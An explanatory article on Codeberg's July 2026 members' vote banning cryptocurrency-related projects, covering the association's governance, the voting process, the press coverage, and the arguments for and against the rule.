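# Codeberg's July 2026 ban on cryptocurrency projects

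## Codeberg and the vote of July 2026

Codeberg is a website where programmers store, share and jointly develop free software. A non-profit association in Berlin, Codeberg e.V., owns and runs it. In July 2026 the association's members voted to add a line to the site's rules forbidding "Content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". In the same round of proposals they barred projects that consist mostly of code written by AI tools. The AI rule got most of the press coverage, but the cryptocurrency rule started an argument about what it forbids, whether cryptocurrency fraud justifies naming the whole field, and what a host for free software is for.

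### A forge and the association behind it

Codeberg is a forge, a site that stores software projects and provides tools for working on them, such as bug lists, code review pages and tests that run whenever the code changes. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the full history of changes to them. A person who wants to change a project opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a discussion thread attached, and the people in charge of the project accept or reject it. Codeberg keeps its own rules in a repository too, and anyone who wants to amend them opens a pull request there, so the argument over cryptocurrency took place in a pull request thread.

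The best-known forge is GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. Codeberg's founders created it because they disliked that sort of arrangement. The preamble to Codeberg's September 2018 *Bylaws* describes a paradox: millions of volunteers write free and open-source software (FLOSS), which anyone may use, study, change and share, and then hand control of it to commercial platforms that run on closed software, mostly under US law. The founders' remedy was a platform as free as the code on it, non-profit and independent of outside companies. The association's formal purpose is to promote the creation, collection, distribution and preservation of free software and other free content.

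Codeberg was small for some years. Its *Monthly Report March 2021* (2021) lists 10,810 repositories, 9,457 users and 110 members. By late 2025, according to a newsletter to members, the site had more than 300,000 repositories and over 200,000 accounts, and the association had 1,208 members and two part-time employees. The latest membership figure, 1,691 paying members, comes from a post on the 2026 budget, in which Codeberg also said that no large sponsor or venture fund could put pressure on its direction. Well-known projects had also started using the site. The programming language Zig announced its move from GitHub at the end of November 2025, and Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, set up a presence in February 2026.

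Most people who use Codeberg have no vote in it. Anyone who accepts the Terms of Use can become a user by opening a free account. To become a member, a person must join the association and pay at least 24 euros a year, or 12 if they have little money. Active members can vote. Supporting members can speak and submit requests at assemblies but cannot vote, and companies can join only as supporting members. Honorary members have the same rights as active members without paying the fee. In late 2025, the association had 1,208 members, of whom 786 were active, 415 supporting and 7 honorary.

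Codeberg's accounts grew faster than its voting membership. In March 2021 it had one voting member for roughly every 110 accounts, and by late 2025 it had one for about every 250. Both figures are rough because some people hold several accounts and many accounts are idle, but the trend is clear enough, and it matters for the dispute over process that followed the vote.

The association's highest body is the general assembly, the members' yearly online meeting. Its tasks include approving the Terms of Use, which requires a simple majority, with a tie counting as a rejection. Only changing the bylaws or dissolving the association requires a two-thirds majority. Between assemblies, the Presidium guides the association. It carries out the assembly's decisions and appoints the executive board, which handles daily business. The assembly elects the Presidium's five to eight members for two years,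 and they may add up to two more.

### A few terms from cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank in charge; a network of computers records who owns it. Most cryptocurrencies keep that record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the network only adds to. Each new batch of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous batch, so altering an old entry would break every later fingerprint. A token is a unit of value that somebody issues on a blockchain, often one that already carries another currency. A wallet is a program that keeps the secret keys an owner uses to sign payments, and anyone who has the keys can spend the money. Bitcoin, the first and best-known cryptocurrency, uses mining to determine who adds the next batch. Computers race to solve a numerical puzzle by repeated guessing, and the winner collects newly made coins, while the electricity the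 losers used is wasted. Some other currencies have replaced mining with methods that use far less power.

### From proposal to ballot

The AI proposal came first, as pull request 1253, titled "ToU extension to prohibit LLM-extrusions". (ToU stands for Terms of Use, and an LLM is a large language model, the type of AI system that writes text and code.) The cryptocurrency proposal followed as pull request 1254, titled "Disallow cryptocurrency projects". *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, a critical post by the blogger マリウス, dates the first proposal to 29 June and the second to 2 July.

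Those dates seem slightly inconsistent with the association's timetable. The AI ballot ran for fourteen days and closed on 22 July, so it must have opened around 8 July, and the assembly met before then. Under the bylaws, a member's request must reach the executive board at least two weeks before the assembly, in this case by about 24 June. The proposers may have filed their requests earlier, with マリウス giving the dates of the published wording, or the assembly may have used its power to take up late requests. If the dates mark the first public appearance of the texts, and the two ballots opened together, outsiders had nine days to notice the AI proposal before voting began and about six to notice the one on cryptocurrency.

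traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces the thread on the cryptocurrency proposal, which contains very little discussion before the result. One participant warned that the clause needed the words "but not limited to", because readers might otherwise take its single example for a complete list. The proposer replied that the text had already gone out for the vote and could not be changed, though the Presidium or the executive board could make small clarifications afterwards. Someone else then asked whether "cryptocurrency-related" was defined anywhere, and the next entry is the announcement that the proposal had passed.

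The assembly also gave members little opportunity to reconsider the proposals. Codeberg's announcement of the AI votes describes a meeting at which members discuss proposals live and vote on them later. One member who attended recalls only a short presentation of each proposal and a few minutes for questions, which were limited to clarification because the text could no longer be changed. This member had wanted to know whether auto-generated projects really strained the servers, but phrased the question badly and got an answer about AI companies' programs scraping the site. The member thought a written thread would have worked better. This is one person's recollection, and the exchange was about the AI proposal, but it agrees with what the proposer of the cryptocurrency rule wrote about the frozen text.

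The surviving description of the voting procedure concerns the AI ballot, and the cryptocurrency ballot presumably looked the same. Each active member received an e-mail with a personal voting code and a link to a web page. The page quoted the amendment and let members agree, disagree or abstain. According to the e-mail, the system raised a counter without storing ballots, and nothing connected the code to the person who used it.

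The ballot was anonymous and did not record members' reasons. When a commenter later asked whether voters had to justify themselves, another cited the association's election regulations and said no. Some members may have voted yes out of disgust at fraud, others because of electricity use or because they thought the rule covered only scams. So the case for the ban has to come from the proposal and from people who defended it in public.

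### One published tally and one missing one

Codeberg announced on 23 July that voting on the AI-code ban had ended the day before, with 358 members in favour, 144 against and 14 abstaining. Turnout was around 50% of active members. Members also passed a companion motion promising never to train AI models on users' code or data.

No such figures have come to light for the cryptocurrency rule. The proposer wrote "This has passed" in the thread and attached the tally as an image. Nobody in the thread repeated the numbers in writing, Codeberg left them out of its announcement, and the press did not report them. The bylaws require only that more members agree than disagree, so the rule may have passed by a few votes or by a landslide. The AI result does not help in estimating the margin, since members could easily feel differently about the two subjects.

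The two ballots probably closed on the same day, though this is also uncertain. Both proposals belonged to the same assembly. In its announcement, Codeberg wrote that "two of the votes" concerned AI and then referred to "the 14-day voting period", which suggests that a single period covered all the votes. マリウス also calls the bans simultaneous. However, in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*, published on the technology site Hackaday on 24 July, Posch (2026) wrote that the AI ban came "on the heels of" the cryptocurrency ban. This could mean that the cryptocurrency ballot ended earlier, but it could equally reflect the order in which the news reached Posch, who gives no date for the cryptocurrency ban.

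The AI figures can be used to estimate how many people decide at Codeberg. They add up to 516 ballots. If that is half of the active members, the association had roughly 1,000 of them in July 2026. This fits the other evidence, since about 65% of the membership was active in late 2025, and 65% of the 1,691 paying members in the budget post would be 1,100. Codeberg had more than 200,000 accounts in late 2025, so there was about one eligible voter for every 200 accounts, and fewer than one vote for the AI-code ban (358 in total) for every 500. The number of accounts has probably grown since then, which would make both shares smaller.

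Only Codeberg's roughly 1,000 active members could vote, and about half of them did. A small electorate is normal for an association, and the turnout was respectable. One commenter in the thread wrongly thought that anyone could have taken part. The OSnews headline *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* is also misleading, because the user base as a whole could not vote.

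### How the news travelled

Codeberg's announcement discussed AI for many paragraphs, from the price of disks to the loss of trust among programmers, but did not mention cryptocurrency. Much of the press also left it out. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026) covers only the two AI votes, and It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* likewise describes two votes, both about AI.

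Posch's headline names cryptocurrency first, but the article gives the subject only one sentence near the top and a link at the end to the amended terms. According to Posch, the community voted on two issues, both concerning AI. The article's only tally, 358 to 144, is for the motion on AI-generated code, but a reader who combined it with the headline could easily think the cryptocurrency ban received 358 votes. Slashdot's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency and LLM-Generated Code Projects* repeated Posch's account.

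Coverage continued to link the two bans. In August, *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reported that the makers of the Helium web browser had removed their copies of its repositories from Codeberg, and tied the departure to both rules.

The announcement did not cover the cryptocurrency ban. People who wanted to know how the AI-code ban would work could read informal guidelines on which projects had nothing to fear, which ones Codeberg would probably tolerate, and which might do better elsewhere. People with cryptocurrency projects had only the twelve-word clause and the thread under pull request 1254, so they went to the thread.

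### The thread after the vote

Users learned of the new terms from a dark blue banner at the top of the site. By the time マリウス saw it, the matter was already settled. Someone also posted the cryptocurrency pull request to Hacker News, a widely read discussion site for programmers. The thread had three comments before the result and gained more than twenty afterwards.

Most responses were hostile. One person had just moved to Codeberg and was furious to find it banning Bitcoin. Another wrote that they built privacy tools for people at risk and could no longer host them there. A programmer with no cryptocurrency project said they would leave anyway, because nobody could tell which projects counted as "related". The maker of a voting system with its own built-in currency pleaded for an exception, having chosen Codeberg for its ethics. A few welcomed the rule, one of them as an ethical stand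 against "a technolibertarian dystopia". People also debated the rule in Codeberg's public chat channel and on the forum of Privacy Guides, a site that recommends privacy software. In a forum thread called *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, someone who dislikes cryptocurrency still thought the rule was "clearly a bad move".

One commenter noticed the link on Hacker News and suggested locking the thread before it turned into a brawl. Another replied that the elites had spoken and did not want the plebeians to debate. The first commenter explained that they were not a member of Codeberg e.V., had not voted, and did not necessarily think the proposal was a good idea either.

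Soon afterwards the Presidium locked the thread, citing "apparent brigading by users from external sites". Brigading is when a crowd from elsewhere swamps a discussion. In the same message, the Presidium stressed that the membership as a whole had made the decision, invited any member unhappy with it to propose a reversal at the next assembly, and endorsed one commenter's milder reading of the clause.

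The timing of the comments and the link on Hacker News are some evidence of brigading, since they suggest that many of the newcomers came from outside. Every comment after the result also bears the label "First-time contributor", but this is weaker evidence, because the label reflects only a person's record in that repository, and few users have reason to contribute to the association's rules. The commenter whose reading the Presidium endorsed also had the label. Several of the complainants clearly had projects on Codeberg and were bound by the new terms. Before the lock prevented further comments, some were sarcastic or abusive, while others raised serious questions, such as who would judge what harms Codeberg's reputation and whether the association would publish a list of affected projects.

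### The dispute over process

マリウス complains that ordinary users heard of the change only once it was final. A banner linking to a discussion or a poll while the question was still open would have given a say to users who are bound by the terms but can't vote on them. マリウス does not claim that the association broke its rules, and grants that an assembly vote is more process than most platforms use.

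The proposals were in a public repository, but hardly anyone outside the association had a reason to look there. Codeberg had contacted users directly before, when it e-mailed all of them about a new privacy policy in 2025. The same year it rewrote the section of its terms on licences, and according to its newsletter it settled on the wording after long discussions with members and the wider community. The cryptocurrency clause passed more hastily. It was public for a few days, its text could not be amended, and there were some minutes of questions. Some of the discontent came from within the association. The member who described the assembly wondered how many of the thousand-odd members had attended, and how many had just received an e-mail asking them to vote.

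Codeberg's defenders can answer that membership exists to let people take part in such decisions. The association pays for the servers out of fees and donations, its members carry the responsibility, and anyone who wants a say can apply to join for two euros a month. The executive board may refuse an applicant without giving reasons, but the applicant can then appeal to the assembly. Since 2025 Codeberg has also held weekly online meetings that are open to everyone. The association's rules don't require it to poll 200,000 account holders, many of whom may never have thought about the association or given it money. GitHub's users have no vote on GitHub's terms either.

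That is a strong defence of the association's right to decide, but it does less for the people who depend on the site. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, an essay about the AI-code ban, accepts that Codeberg is entirely within its rights. But he argues that a software project needs a host that is predictable and reasonably neutral toward the software it stores, rather than a democratic one, and that a democracy without a clear constitution can do worse on both counts than a corporation. His argument applies at least as strongly to the cryptocurrency rule, which Codeberg explained to users less fully than it did the AI rule. Earlier notice, such as a banner, would have met part of the objection, but not the question of how far any majority of members should be able to go.

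Members who oppose the cryptocurrency rule have a faster remedy than the one the Presidium mentioned. Under the bylaws, once the association has more than 1,000 members, 100 of them can demand an extraordinary assembly in writing, and the Presidium must call it immediately. The AI-code ban had 144 votes against it, but the number of members who opposed the cryptocurrency rule is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether its opponents could gather 100 signatures.

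## The case for the ban

The ballot was secret, so it does not show why the majority voted for the rule, and supporters wrote little about their reasons. The proposer never argued for the rule in the thread. The available evidence is the proposal's references, the reasons another forge published for a similar ban in 2022, and comments by supporters, at least one of whom was not a member.

### What the proposal pointed to

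One critic, demanding to know how cryptocurrency projects hurt Codeberg, listed what appear to be the proposal's references. In the copy of the thread at traeai, they are a Codeberg forum page whose address contains the words "taking a stance against cryptocurrency" and issues 794 and 2184 in Codeberg's community tracker. The critic then quotes a sentence about fraud from SourceHut, another forge.

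The references suggest that the idea had come up at Codeberg before 2026, but they added little to the debate. The critic got only an error message from the forum page, and nobody in the thread summarised the two issues or repeated any of their arguments. The sentence from SourceHut is more useful because the announcement it comes from is still online. Two other critics also thought Codeberg was following SourceHut's decision, and nobody from Codeberg contradicted them.

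### SourceHut's reasons

On 31 October 2022, SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, announced that the site would prohibit projects related to cryptocurrency or blockchains from the start of 2023 (DeVault, 2022, *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*).

The first reason is fraud. DeVault associates both fields with swindles and high-risk investments that exploit people in economic hardship, at a time of growing inequality. This is a more serious charge than a complaint about gambling, because people who are short of money have the most reason to hope for a quick gain and can least afford the loss.

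DeVault sees very little to weigh against this. According to the announcement, cryptocurrency has few or no legitimate uses, and people mostly turn to it for get-rich-quick schemes and crime. Its examples of crime are ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays), illicit trade and sanctions evasion. Cryptocurrency helps with all of these because no bank can block the payment.

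The environmental argument for the ban is that cryptocurrency projects often encourage large-scale waste of energy and electronics. This argument applies much more to currencies that rely on mining, such as Bitcoin, than to those that have stopped using it.

DeVault also says in the announcement that hosting these projects on SourceHut exposes new victims to the scams and harms the reputation of the site and its community.

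Much of the argument depends on that last sentence. Fraud, ransomware and wasted electricity are reasons to dislike cryptocurrency, and perhaps reasons for a government to regulate it, but a forge needs a further reason to treat them as its concern. DeVault gives one, but no example of anyone who lost money through a project on SourceHut, or of a user who left because of one. That is understandable in a short notice to users, but anyone who reuses the argument will still need that evidence.

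SourceHut's ban also covered projects that advertise their use of a blockchain, while Codeberg's clause names only cryptocurrency. DeVault granted that the basic idea of a blockchain might be useful, but he thought most of these projects had the same social problems as cryptocurrency, so he included them for the time being and left room for exceptions. Codeberg's clause gives only one of DeVault's reasons, the harm to the host's reputation.

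Protecting Codeberg's reputation and preventing harm are different grounds for a ban. An honest project could damage Codeberg's reputation because many people despise cryptocurrency, and a well-disguised scam might not damage it until somebody exposed the scam. Supporters would presumably answer that cryptocurrency has earned its bad reputation through its promoters' conduct, so the two grounds seldom lead to different results.

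### The argument step by step

No supporter set out the whole argument in order. Combining DeVault's reasons with the supporters' comments gives something like this:

1. Harmful projects dominate the field of cryptocurrency.
2. A respected host lends credibility to the projects it stores.
3. A host that lives on donations depends on its good name.
4. Sorting harmless projects from harmful ones takes up volunteers' time, which is scarce.
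5. People whose projects the host refuses can take them elsewhere.
6. A host may refuse a whole field if most of it does harm, if sorting it would cost too much, and if the people it turns away have somewhere to go.

So Codeberg may refuse cryptocurrency projects.

The first five premises are mainly factual, although people have to decide what counts as harm and how much work is too much. The sixth is a value judgement. Supporters rarely state it, but without it the facts lead to no conclusion about what Codeberg may do. Someone who believes a host must judge every project on its own merits can accept all the facts and still reject the ban.

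**Harmful projects.** Some opponents of the rule largely accept that harm is common. One critic in the thread despised the amount of fraud in the field, and another thought a ban on scams of any kind entirely reasonable. The claim that harmful projects dominate is harder to support. DeVault's statement is about what people mostly use the technology for, which may differ from the kinds of projects a forge hosts. A scam token may need only a few copied lines and no public development, while a library that checks digital signatures can take years of open work. Most of the money in cryptocurrency could therefore go to frauds even if most of the cryptocurrency repositories on Codeberg were harmless. No supporter offered a count of those repositories.

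DeVault does not explain how a repository exposes people to a scam, but it could make the scam look credible. A promoter can send possible buyers to a public repository as proof that a real product exists, and few buyers can read the code. A fake wallet is more direct, since someone who trusts the site might install it and type in their secret keys. Codeberg's ethical reputation would make a scam there more convincing than one on a site with no particular principles. This mechanism is plausible, and it is probably the best reason for a code-hosting site in particular to care about cryptocurrency fraud. The ban's supporters gave no example of it happening on Codeberg, so its scale is unknown.

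Codeberg depends on goodwill because it lives on fees and donations, and there is some evidence that restrictions can attract support. On Hacker News, one donor cited Codeberg's long-standing refusal to host anything but free software as a reason for donating. In the comments on Slashdot's copy of the article by Posch, a programmer who had been putting off a move from GitHub said the news was reassuring enough to start. Neither singled out cryptocurrency, since the donor was discussing an older restriction and the programmer was responding to news of both bans. Other users announced that they would leave, so Codeberg's need for goodwill does not by itself show which policy would protect its reputation.

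Another argument for the ban concerns how Codeberg spends donations. In its post on the AI-code ban, Codeberg wrote that a type of drive it had bought for 700 euros some years earlier now cost 3,700, and that it did not want to spend donations on storing large projects with almost no users. The principle that an association should spend donations on its mission applies equally to cryptocurrency projects. The complaint about storage is harder to apply to them, since no supporter claimed that they take up unusual amounts of space.

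Codeberg's volunteer moderators were already stretched. In February 2025, attackers flooded projects that advocated tolerance and equal rights with abusive messages. Codeberg's *we stay strong against hate and hatred* (2025) acknowledges that the messages often stayed up for as long as half an hour, and occasionally longer because too few people were available to remove them. Moderators can recognise an abusive message in seconds, but deciding whether a new token is an honest experiment or a fraud could take them hours and require some knowledge of finance.

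People who run forges had another reason to be tired of cryptocurrency. When a forge runs automatic tests for free, someone can submit a job that looks like a test but mines coins, and keep them while the host pays for the electricity. DeVault, quoted by the programmer Willison (2021), described massive abuse of this kind across the industry, which had taken up thousands of hours of hosts' engineering time as attackers kept finding ways round each defence.

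That experience may well have influenced how DeVault, and perhaps some Codeberg members, see the field. But it is only weak support for a ban on cryptocurrency projects. The miners were abusing test servers, often presumably with no genuine project, and a host can block them without removing anyone's wallet software. DeVault's 2022 announcement implies that SourceHut was closing miners' accounts before it had any rule against cryptocurrency projects.

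Banning a whole field saves moderators the time of sorting its projects only if they enforce the ban against the whole field. The commenter whose interpretation the Presidium endorsed expected them to deal only with the worst and most obvious offenders, one project at a time, because volunteers are short and banning a project is more work than leaving it alone. If so, moderators still have to sort the projects. A supporter could still say that the clause saves some effort, because it gives moderators a rule to cite against an obvious scam and cuts short the argument that would otherwise follow. But a rule against scams would provide most of that benefit.

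Supporters emphasized that a project loses little if Codeberg refuses to host it, because it can go elsewhere. The commenter in the thread who was not yet a member wrote that many sites already accept cryptocurrency projects. On Hacker News, others pointed out that the projects' programmers can run Forgejo, the free software behind Codeberg, themselves. A Slashdot commenter put the price of a suitable rented server at 3 euros, plus at least 3 more for automated tests. Another suggested that critics copy Codeberg's whole model by starting a donation-funded host at home and expanding it as money came in.

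One commenter on Hacker News went further and argued that it is healthy for projects to spread out, because the owner of a site that hosts everyone's work can sell the data for AI training and make it harder to connect from outside. On this view, a selective Codeberg is part of a better internet made up of many small hosts, each with a clear purpose. That arrangement suits programmers who can maintain a server better than it suits those who can't, or whose projects need contributors who already have accounts on a large forge.

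The number of suitable hosts also shrinks as more of them follow the same reasoning. When DeVault told users in 2022 how to leave SourceHut, he named Codeberg as a possible destination. Some cryptocurrency projects may have followed that advice and now have to move again. GitHub remains an option, but people often chose SourceHut or Codeberg to get away from it.

The ease of moving is also a problem for DeVault's claim about new victims. If a scam can switch hosts in an afternoon, Codeberg's refusal does little to protect the scam's targets. The refusal would protect them only if Codeberg offered something valuable that other hosts do not, in which case honest projects would lose it too. Supporters can reasonably answer that the ban need not reduce the total amount of fraud to be worthwhile, because its purpose may be to keep Codeberg from taking part. The association used similar reasoning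 about AI-generated code when it described a change to its terms as "a strong signal about our mission".

### Technology and neutrality

The dispute over particular harms reflects a disagreement about whether a host should judge software by its effects at all. One critic in the thread argued that cryptocurrency repositories almost always contain tools, which people can use for good or ill, so users are to blame for misuse. The supporter who was not yet a member rejected this view and praised Codeberg for standing up for projects that benefit humanity, "without pretending that technology is neutral". The supporter thought cryptocurrency and AI-generated projects do more harm than good to society, on a scale that people fail to comprehend.

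The supporter did not explain why technology is not neutral, but there is a reasonable argument for it. A tool's design makes some uses easier than others. A payment system in which no one can reverse a transfer suits an extortionist very well, whatever its inventor intended. The same design can help someone whose government controls the banks. A design can therefore be judged by its effects, but to conclude against cryptocurrency, supporters still need the factual claim that its harm outweighs its good.

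Supporters can similarly argue that accepting a project is as much a decision about how to use Codeberg's money as refusing one, because Codeberg pays to store every project it accepts with money that people gave for a purpose. SourceHut (2026) took this position in an August post explaining its own ban on AI-generated work, saying that it has politics like every organisation and prefers to tell users what they are.

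SourceHut considered AI a suitable subject for a policy because it overlaps with software development and open source, which its staff understand well. It did not conclude that a forge should have a policy on everything. Its staff hold firm beliefs about Palestine, for example, but it said they lack the background to make wise rules on the subject, and that a rule would stir up controversy without helping anyone.

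Cryptocurrency only partly passes SourceHut's test. People who run a forge can tell whether a project needs a blockchain or is using the word to attract investors, and they may recognise a fake wallet. But they have no special knowledge of sanctions or of how poor households invest. By this test, Codeberg's members have fairly good grounds for a rule against software that deceives its users, but weaker grounds for judging cryptocurrency's place in the world economy.

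Codeberg had also taken public positions before. In its post on the February 2025 attacks, it said that fighting hate and far-right forces was important to it. A supporter can fairly see the cryptocurrency rule as another case of Codeberg acting on its values. But the earlier stand was more directly connected to the site, because the attackers were abusing Codeberg's own users.

An exchange on Slashdot showed how much the supporters' case depends on who has the burden of proof. An anonymous critic wrote that a competent society does not demand that a new technology disappear. Another commenter asked why a technology should be protected just because it exists. If that is the right question, cryptocurrency developers have to show that their work does some good before they can expect donors to pay to store it. Codeberg does not require developers of text editors or games to show this. Their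 projects need only have a free licence and follow the site's other rules.

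## The case against the ban

Many of the rule's opponents objected to how it treats cryptocurrency, without arguing that cryptocurrency is good for the world. Someone who considers the whole field worthless could still agree with much of what they wrote.

### Banning fraud instead of a field

One critic in the thread despised cryptocurrency fraud but thought it extreme to ban a whole category of software because of its bad actors. Another critic, in the copy of the thread at traeai, asked about someone who is studying blockchains and wants to write their own currency. A learning exercise like that is plainly a cryptocurrency project, even though it takes nobody's money.

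If a host should judge each project by what it does, it should allow an honest wallet even when most wallets are fakes, because the wallet's programmer has deceived nobody. Some critics called the scams isolated cases, which is doubtful, but their argument holds even if scams are common.

The best example in the thread is DirectDemocracy, a voting system whose maker pleaded for an exception. Its currency, the drachma, rewards people for time spent on civic work. According to the maker, a lottery replaces mining, so the system needs little computing power. Every participant receives a daily basic income in drachmas, which lose value over time by design, making them useless to speculators. If that description is accurate, DeVault's complaints about risky investments and wasted energy don't apply to it.

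Codeberg could also already remove frauds before the vote. A sentence in its March 2026 terms allowed it to suspend any account used for activities that harmed the association or its platform, even if the terms did not list those activities. Dr_Jeff (2026) quotes the sentence in *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them*, an entry on a site that annotates terms of service. The commenter whose reading the Presidium endorsed agreed that a scam would already have broken the terms. Supporters can answer that naming cryptocurrency warns people in advance, which a general power to suspend accounts does not. The older sentence was also hardly clearer than the new clause, since Dr_Jeff took it to forbid negative opinions about Codeberg.

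Another option is a rule about conduct. GitHub forbids content that directly supports an unlawful attack or malware campaign, but makes an allowance for "dual-use" code, meaning code that also had a legitimate purpose before the abuse began. A forge could similarly ban repositories that support an active scam and allow other cryptocurrency projects.

Supporters of the ban would reply that volunteers still have to find the swindles. One critic argued that a project with no token and no means of speculation can only be trying to secure people's money, not take it. Moderators could use this as a shortcut and check a project in minutes, but they would pass fake wallets, which have no token of their own and steal from anyone who trusts them. They would also flag DirectDemocracy, which has a token but apparently swindles nobody. The test could still work as a first filter if moderators treated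 fake wallets as malware. They would then need to look closely only at projects that issue tokens, presumably a small share of all cryptocurrency projects.

### Where the reasoning would lead

The critic who described cryptocurrency repositories as tools also named other tools with a bad reputation, starting with BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files directly between users' computers. Parodying SourceHut's reasoning, the critic wrote that people mostly use BitTorrent for piracy and that it, too, takes up the world's bandwidth and computing power. The critic asked whether Codeberg would ban BitTorrent projects next, and then YouTube downloaders. Continuing the parody, the critic added that encrypted messaging would have to follow, because "only criminals use Matrix". Matrix is a chat network that offers encryption, and a post in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects* mentions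 that Codeberg's own public channel is on it.

The critic took the premise that a host may refuse a kind of software if people mostly use it for bad ends, and applied it to software that free-software programmers tend to like. Supporters can accept the premise and dispute the comparison. People use BitTorrent to distribute Linux and encrypted chat for ordinary conversation, whereas DeVault sees few or no legitimate uses for cryptocurrency. The disagreement is then about how much good each technology does. The supporter who was not yet a member dismissed such predictions as coming from "crypto grifters".

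Supporters can also distinguish cryptocurrency projects from video downloaders by their effect on Codeberg's reputation. Most people on Codeberg presumably have nothing against a video downloader, so hosting one does not hurt the site's reputation among them. The same supporter even praised Codeberg for not obeying "stupid DMCA takedown requests", which are removal demands under US copyright law. But if reputation decides what a site hosts, a tool is safe only while the site's community approves of it. An encrypted messenger would be allowed because programmers like encryption, and it could be banned if they changed their minds. This is one reason people fear further bans.

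### Payments that banks will not carry

DeVault's reasons for SourceHut's ban included illicit trade and sanctions evasion. The critic who brought up BitTorrent replied that ordinary people in sanctioned countries depend on both to buy goods and to exchange money with people abroad without being prosecuted by their own governments under laws on "foreign agents", "extremism" or "terrorism".

The critic gives the example of an anti-war transgender person stuck in Russia who buys hormone medicine from a laboratory with Monero, a currency designed to hide who paid whom. A friend uses USDT, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar, to rent a server abroad and runs a VPN on it, an encrypted connection that gets around Russia's internet restrictions. Sanctions make it hard to pay a foreign supplier from a Russian bank account, and a bank transfer would also leave a record for the authorities. The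 critic did not say whether these were real people, but the story is plausible.

In this example, cryptocurrency helps people break the law, but breaking the law looks justified. Listing the crimes that cryptocurrency makes easier is therefore not enough to show whether the technology does more harm than good.

Removing a wallet's repository from Codeberg would not disable copies that people have already installed. It could harm users later, if the programmers lost time or contributors in the move and security fixes arrived late. The critic expected each tool to end up either with a "greedy corporate" host that might impose its own restrictions, or on its own small server, where it would be harder to maintain and to reach. No supporter in the thread answered the example directly. Supporters could reply that a wallet on another forge works just as well, and that the features protecting this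 person also protect extortionists. Neither side offered evidence of how many people depend on cryptocurrency in this way.

### Leaving to be safe

One programmer decided to leave Codeberg despite not having a cryptocurrency project. The programmer had written a toolkit for CBOR, a compact format for storing data. CBOR has nothing to do with money, but Cardano, a cryptocurrency, uses it heavily. The programmer couldn't tell whether that made the toolkit "cryptocurrency related" and didn't want to wait to find out.

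This was a defensible choice. If moderators remove a project, its users find broken links and its programmers have to rebuild elsewhere in a hurry. A programmer who leaves early can choose when to move and redirect users in advance, so even a small risk of removal may justify the trouble. Swindlers have less to lose because they can replace a banned account with a new one. An anonymous commenter under Slashdot's copy of Posch's article argued more generally that blanket bans take access away from legitimate users while bad actors carry on.

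SourceHut gave less cause for such fears. DeVault gave people two months, until 1 January 2023, to move their projects. He also said the change would not affect projects that merely asked for donations in cryptocurrency, although he strongly discouraged the practice. Codeberg's clause contains no deadline and no such exception.

So far there is little evidence that projects are leaving in large numbers. Helium's departure, which Sudhanshu K linked to both bans, involved only duplicate copies of its repositories. Meanwhile, other programmers were arriving. In *Haskell on Codeberg*, a thread on the Haskell programming language's forum, a participant announced a shared home for Haskell projects on the site, but warned that Codeberg's policy against AI and "crypto projects" made it the wrong place for some. GHCup, a tool for installing Haskell, still moved there. Another participant, who already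 ran their own host, thought Codeberg was suitable for a second copy.

The commenter whose reading the Presidium endorsed tried to calm people who were thinking of leaving. The commenter argued that vague rules are dangerous on a big platform because acting on complaints is easier and safer than investigating them. At Codeberg nobody has a right to get a cryptocurrency project removed, so moderators can dismiss a false complaint without disproving it. This is a good answer to the fear of malicious complaints, but it helps less with the CBOR programmer's worry about what Codeberg's own moderators would decide.

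### A critic with no project at stake

In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, マリウス describes leaving GitHub over its slow interface, Microsoft's power over other people's projects and stories of arbitrary account bans. Codeberg changed its terms only a few months after the move. Neither of Codeberg's bans affects マリウス, who writes all code by hand and has no cryptocurrency project.

マリウス is not much troubled by the AI ban but objects more strongly to the ban on "legitimate cryptocurrency projects", which マリウス suspects Codeberg added only because people still remember cryptocurrency as the villain of the years before AI. マリウス also thinks the reputation clause "sounds like legalese" for Codeberg having neither a solid reason nor a number of bad precedents.

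The suspicion about timing is probably unfair, because the idea seems to have come up at Codeberg before 2026. The complaint about precedents is stronger, because neither the proposer nor any supporter cited a cryptocurrency project that had damaged Codeberg.

マリウス concedes that cryptocurrency may have produced more outright scams than almost any other area of software, but rejects a ban on the whole category as the remedy. マリウス argues that a personal project has only ever needed a working build, ideally a licence and perhaps a short description. Once a host can remove a whole category for harming its reputation, it is judging code by whether it fits a position the host has taken, rather than by whether it is legal, functional or useful. マリウス considers that close to censorship. Ronacher wants a neutral host out of a similar concern.

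One reader mocked this for treating any choice not to host something as censorship. "Censorship" is a poor fit, because Codeberg cannot stop anyone from publishing the same code elsewhere. But マリウス is right that Codeberg's test has changed. Codeberg had always refused software without a free licence, and programmers could fix that by changing the licence. If the objection is to wallets themselves, changing the licence won't make one acceptable.

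### The proposal for a separate tier

マリウス would let both kinds of project stay, under conditions. Authors would tick a box to declare that a repository contains AI-generated code or relates to cryptocurrency. Codeberg would put these repositories on a separate infrastructure tier with fewer resources and fixed quotas, and might charge the authors for what they use. Each of these repositories would carry an automatic disclaimer that Codeberg takes no responsibility for it, which could also say that Codeberg disapproves of cryptocurrency. Authors caught hiding this kind of content would be banned immediately and permanently.

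The quotas and fees are a sensible response to projects that use too much storage or run too many automated tests. But Codeberg's stated reason for the cryptocurrency ban is reputation. マリウス cites Codeberg's announcement to argue that resource use is the actual problem, but Codeberg gave that reason for the AI-code ban. A scam token may take up almost no space, so a quota would not stop it, and a fee could make matters worse by giving Codeberg income from projects it considers disreputable.

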